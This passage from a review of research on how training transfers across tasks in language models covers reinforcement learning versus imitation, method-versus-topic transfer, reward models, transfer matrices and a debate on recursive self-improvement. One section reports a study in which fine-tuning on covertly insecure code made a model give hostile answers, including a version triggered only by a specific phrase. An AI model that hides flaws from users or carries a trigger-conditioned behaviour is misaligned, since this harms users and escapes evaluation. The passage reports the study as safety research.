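In the extreme case, reinforcement learning leaves the model with only the favoured strategies, in their original proportions. Suppose that on a new task the model picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and always carries them out correctly. If mathematics training favours A and B, reinforcement learning raises A to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. In the same theory, imitation leaves only the strategies that the demonstrations support most, which might be A alone.

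| Strategies that work on the new task | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B and C | 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Imitation can therefore transfer very well or very badly, depending on the teacher. The proofs assume that the model's features are fixed, which is not true of a real network.

To look for such a change, the researchers had a language model label the strategy in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after mathematics training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the answers used three strategies before training and only one after. This fits the theory, but the questions covered mathematics, science and programming, and the researchers did not count strategies on the instruction-following and fact-checking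 tests where the model got worse. The repeated tool requests also look more like a change of habit than of strategy.

About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that did not occur in the 16 original answers to that question. The model may already have used such strategies before training, because a strategy used in one answer out of 100 would be missing from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time.

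Rare strategies matter most when a model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 0.01% of attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 64%. Training could cause that increase just by making the model use a rare strategy more often.

BoxNet is a planning test about moving coloured boxes to their targets. After mathematics training, Qwen and Gemma each solved a larger share of its problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Qwen's share rose from 34% to 51%, and Gemma's from 16% to 30%. Qwen's accuracy with one attempt also rose, from 3.8% to 9.9%, but Gemma's fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

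On AIME 2024, Qwen's one-attempt accuracy more than doubled, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. The original model had solved one of the two lost problems in only three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one, so chance could explain the drop.

### Shared method or shared topic

If strategies are what carries over, a worked example should help more when it shares a method with the new problem than when it shares a topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They made four sets of 500 problems, each pairing one of two topics, probability or combinatorics, with one of two methods. The methods were finding an invariant, which is a quantity that a process never changes, and double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing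 the results.

When the target was probability problems that use an invariant, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on combinatorics problems that use an invariant and another on probability problems that use double counting, then tested both on the target. Each of the four sets took a turn as the target. Every set therefore served once as the source with the same method and once as the source with the same topic, so the overall difference could not come from one set being better for training.

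A second experiment repeated the first with number theory and geometry, using two other methods: the pigeonhole principle and counting the unwanted cases. Each experiment used five base models and four targets, for a total of 40 comparisons. The shared method did better in all 40, by an average of 10.8 points in the first experiment and 14.3 in the second.

Similar wording cannot explain the result, because problems on the same topic were closer in wording to the target than problems that used the same method. In the first experiment, training Qwen3-4B on the same method raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, while training on the same topic with a different method lowered it by 6.3.

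The problems were more clear-cut than most real ones. A language model generated them, and the researchers kept only those that it also solved by the intended method without being told to use it. Many real problems need several methods, and a developer may not know in advance which ones. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights.

### From checkable answers to conversation

A program can check a mathematical answer but not whether advice is good. For open-ended requests, developers use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score replies. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the questions from that of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions at a time with the same reinforcement learning method.

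| Questions | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

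Training on conversation, without any reference answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation much less. The model trained on mathematics with the answer checker still scored higher than the conversation-trained model on the hardest mathematics, the AIME problems (14.3% against 11.7%), and on MBPP, a second programming test (61.1% against 56.4%).

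The similar mathematics scores may mean that most of this gain came from abilities the model already had. The gain had largely appeared after 1,000 questions, and the mathematics-trained model improved at programming with almost no programming questions. Yin and colleagues suggest the scores may also be similar because a strong reward model can itself identify correct reasoning. The conversation scores may be inflated, since another language model judged the replies and may favour the same kinds of reply as the reward model. A version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting still showed a clear gap, 77.0 to 62.8.

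### Measuring transfer between many tasks

To measure transfer among more than two kinds of task, researchers can train on each in turn, test on all of them and put the results in a matrix. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that take images as well as text, training on one category of visual problem at a time and testing on new types of problem from every category. The table shows the change in score, in points.

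| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

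Most transfer was positive, and training on geometry caused three of the five losses. Meng and colleagues suggest that geometry is too narrow, because many of its problems only require reading a quantity off the picture. They also see a hierarchy of skills, because logic training helped cognition more than cognition training helped logic. But cognition improved by at least 4.6 points whatever the model trained on, so that score may just have been easy to raise. Each category had only two new types of problem for testing, so the smallest differences mean little.

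The differences were larger in games that require many moves. Training on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses ice without falling into holes, raised the score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered the score on the number game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. But training on Minesweeper raised the FrozenLake score to 45.3.

A developer can use such measurements to decide what to train on next. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on six kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on questions about tables raised accuracy by 14.6 points at predicting what programs do, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable subjects, which the researchers think is because the models had already seen so much of it before this training.

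A full matrix requires a separate training run for each subject, so their method estimates transfer during a single run.

1. It measures how much the model can currently learn from a subject, using the average size of the GRPO scores. These are zero when all the answers to a problem are right or all are wrong.
2. It compares the subject's recent gradients with those of the other subjects. Gradients that point in similar directions suggest that training on one subject will help the others.
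3. It combines the two measures, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and samples high-scoring subjects more often.

Training with random sampling raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over 14 tests from 17.8% to 31.8%. The best competing schedule reached 32.1%, and this schedule reached 33.9%. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, this schedule beat the best alternative by 1.6 points. The schedule therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from training on all six subjects in any order.

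### Narrow training with broad side effects

Training on a narrow task can also spread unwanted behavior to other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated, open-ended questions, while the original model never did.

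The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause. Underspecification is again a plausible explanation. The original examples may have fit two descriptions equally well, "write insecure code" and "act against the user", and training may have strengthened the broader one.

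In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The trained model behaved badly mainly when that phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

To find out where such traits come from, researchers need to measure what makes them more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If this method works for unwanted traits, developers could change the part of training that rewards those traits instead of correcting the finished model.

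### How far frontier models generalise

Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in the strongest models reflects general ability. Patel (September 2026) put related questions to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems that develop better AI systems.

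In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the discussion, 张 writes that Schulman said AI might surpass the best human experts at all mental work done on a computer in three to four years. To do so, models would have to perform well on many tasks for which no developer has built a training set.

O'Neill said that progress can look smoother than it is. During reinforcement learning, a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but averaged over dozens of tasks, such jumps look like steady improvement. It is therefore unclear how much of the progress comes from training on more tasks. However, O'Neill also said that learning carries over to tasks that take longer, which suggests real generalisation.

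Millidge told Patel that if there is no explosive progress by 2036, the most likely reason will be that models continue to excel on every benchmark but fail to take hold in the real world. Schulman said that new models repeatedly impress people at first and then start to seem dull, because their judgement in research and engineering is still weak. He also said that reinforcement learning narrows creative writing, so that models reuse the same themes and characters' names. This resembles the fall in the number of strategies per question.

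Learning during deployment is another unsolved problem. O'Neill reported that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by imitation. Reinforcement learning preserves these abilities better because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. This agrees with most of the experiments on mathematics, though Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause substantial losses of ability.

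Someone can expect very rapid progress and still think that current models generalise poorly in some ways. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030 but argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs.

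Controlled experiments cannot yet settle the disagreement. In the mathematics, conversation and scheduling experiments, researchers trained open models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and the largest effects differed even between two models of similar size. Lambert warns that full post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for most researchers, which makes it harder to repeat such experiments on the strongest models.

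Theory guarantees accuracy only on familiar kinds of question. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed what models had learned from reinforcement learning into very small updates. This let them guarantee accuracy within 6–11% of the measured value in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee covers new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. Extending it to another distribution requires labelled examples from that distribution, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of their number.
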